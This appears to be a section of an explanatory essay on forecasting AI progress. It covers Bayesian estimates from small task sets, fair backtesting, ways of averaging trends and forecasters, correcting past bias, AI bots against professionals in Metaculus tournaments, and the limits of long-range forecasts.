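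Results from small task sets need careful interpretation even before any forecasting. If a model solves 15 out of 15 tasks, the textbook standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that its true success rate is known exactly. A Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is below 83%. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues) provides software for such estimates, intended especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Its models are hierarchical, so the estimate for each task also uses results from related tasks.

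### Backtesting on the data of the time

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past dates and compares its forecasts with what followed. A fair backtest uses the data as first published. In late February 2026, METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 in March. A backtest from late February that starts from 12 hours uses information nobody had then, and starts 0.27 doublings below the published figure. METR's January tasks pose a similar problem because they shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 without any new model. Forecasters should therefore save dated copies of the tables they use. They can also score each backtest against both the first reported value and the corrected one to see how much of the error came from measurement.

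Backtests of AI forecasters leak more easily because the model may have read the outcome in training. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models only simulated ignorance of the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claims its system performs indistinguishably from superforecasters on past questions. According to Metaculus, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, leaks affected 1.65% of the search results, and the only live test covered 64 markets. Metaculus considers this the most careful backtest-based claim of parity, but still not conclusive.

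### Averaging trends and people

When trends fitted to different periods disagree, a forecaster can average them, but the result depends on which quantity they average. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the 207-day doubling time gives a horizon of 18.1 hours after a year, and the 89-day doubling time gives 91.5 hours.

| What one averages | Forecast after one year |
|---|---|
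| The two doubling times | 29 hours |
| The two numbers of doublings per year | 41 hours |
| The two final horizons | 55 hours |

The middle row is the most natural choice if errors are about as likely to be one doubling too high as one too low. The interval should also account for the disagreement between the two trends. If both are equally plausible, the choice between them adds a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings, more than twice the measurement error in the first example above.

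Some forecasters give different methods different weights. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each author assigned weights to three ways of anchoring the forecast of when AI will automate coding, and the group's model combined them.

Averaging forecasts works best when the forecasters have much the same information and differ mainly through random error, but it wastes information when each knows something the others don't. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) discuss both cases in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Suppose three forecasters start from a base rate of 20% and each moves to 40%. If all three read the same report, the combined forecast should be 40%. If each had independent evidence, each forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by 2.67, and applying all three updates to the base rate gives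 a combined forecast of 83%.

With forecasts of AI, the first case is probably more common. Many people read the same launch posts and the same METR chart, just as the articles about the Mythos drafts all came from one text. A useful habit is to trace each source back to whoever made the measurement and count each measurement once. For errors that are correlated but not identical, the number of independent forecasters that n people are worth is

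n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand provide about as much as 1.7. Adding one person who works from different data is then more useful than adding hundreds who work from the same data.

### When a past bias is worth correcting

Last year's errors can be used to estimate the bias in this year's forecasts. Subtracting that estimate removes the real bias but adds the error in the estimate. In expected squared error, a full correction replaces the square of the bias with the square of the estimate's standard error, so it helps only if the bias is larger than that standard error.

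The 2025 survey fails this test. Its benchmark medians were too low by an average of 0.27 in log-odds, with a standard error between 0.34 and 0.76, depending on how far the four outcomes moved together. A partial correction is still reasonable. If a forecaster's biases are typically around 0.3 in size, the usual formula for shrinking a noisy estimate is

correction = mean error × 0.3² / (0.3² + standard error²)

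This gives 0.12 for the smaller standard error and 0.04 for the larger one. A median forecast of 62% would rise to 65% or 63%, respectively, and either change is too small to matter much.

Forecasters can recognise mechanical mistakes without statistics. A revenue forecast that starts from a four-month-old figure is too low for a known reason, so a forecaster can correct the method after a single case. The argument for widening intervals is also stronger than the argument for shifting medians, because Carlini's result doesn't depend on how any question turned out.

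Several years of errors in the same direction are harder to correct for. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, it says that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts told the blog that AI capabilities are so correlated that these errors may amount to one large miss, after which errors should return to normal. Others suspect that in AI, starting from historical base rates does worse than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws.

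If the first group is right, there is about one independent outcome, and correcting for it would mostly add noise. The AI Digest's respondents were nearly right on benchmarks in 2025, which is some evidence for that view. But a forecaster who expects slower progress than they did has more reason to adjust upwards.

### AI systems as forecasters

Tournaments for AI forecasters are a better place to learn which methods help, because they provide hundreds of outcomes on varied subjects, which forecasts of AI progress lack. Changing the prompt does little. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts on five models. Before correcting for the number of comparisons, six seemed to help and one written by a superforecaster seemed to hurt. Metaculus found that the choice of model mattered most, but the software around the model added 5 to 11 points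 per question among the five best bots of autumn 2025. Metaculus equates that gain to about nine months of progress in the models.

Metaculus also tested recalibration, which adjusts forecasts with the same formula used above for linking tests. A slope b above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards it. Fitting the formula to two quarters of resolved questions improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The gain is small, but the bots had answered enough questions to make it statistically solid.

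The evidence for other habits is weaker. In a survey of 39 bot makers, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% in the bottom half. Using more research sources and capping extreme probabilities were also associated with higher scores. But careful builders may have these habits and score well for other reasons.

Metaculus has compared a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters in five tournaments. A negative score means the bots did worse.

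| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The jump in spring 2026 would have surprised anyone who extrapolated from the first four results. The professionals won 64% of the 99 questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, better than the best single bot's −4.5, but larger teams did worse because they included weaker members.

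In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical link between old and new questions. It planned to collect new predictions in the autumn. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had described such tournament results as closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

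AI forecasters are now good enough to include in any average of forecasts, but their record on general questions may not carry over to questions about AI progress. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking an AI forecaster to assume a fast-progress view only makes it raise every AI-related estimate, without working out what the view implies. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they also did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to a benchmark if compute stopped growing, than on ordinary ones.

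### From one year to ten

Even a long track record on one-year questions may be weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for 2036 is. Muehlhauser notes that most forecasts in the best-known tournaments looked only one to six months ahead. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so readers couldn't use short-run scores to decide whose long-term estimates to believe.

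You also can't tell from a single year's results whether a forecaster's errors are independent from year to year or all come from one wrong assumption about the trend. Suppose the yearly error in the growth of time horizons is typically half a doubling. Over ten years, independent errors would add up to 1.6 doublings, a factor of three, while errors from one wrong assumption would add up to five doublings, a factor of 32.

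A commenter on *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* argues that predictability differs between subjects, so forecasters should measure it for the questions they care about instead of asking whether long-range forecasting works in general. Tetlock and colleagues found some evidence for this in forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise hadn't helped at short range, so the short-range results were informative about long-range accuracy.

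That evidence transfers poorly to AI benchmarks. The researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change, with at most a quarter changing over 25 years, whereas scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from near zero to near the maximum in 14 months. The researchers also warn that their samples were small and their forecasters hurried.

Short-range questions can still test a long-range forecast if it includes intermediate values. The AI Futures Project checks *AI 2027* this way, and its August 2026 update estimated that actual progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% for 2025. Such checks can show whether a forecast has been too fast or too slow so far, but not whether the acceleration it predicts for later years will happen.

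A forecaster can learn more by asking on the same day about the same quantity one, two, three and five years ahead, as Steinhardt's contest did for four successive years. The results then show whether errors grow slowly, as independent errors do, or in proportion to time. But the questions have to remain usable for that long. If a benchmark's owner has a 30% chance of replacing it in any given year, the chance of at least one replacement is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, within three years and 83% within five. Over such periods, the fallback rule is more likely to decide the outcome than the original test.
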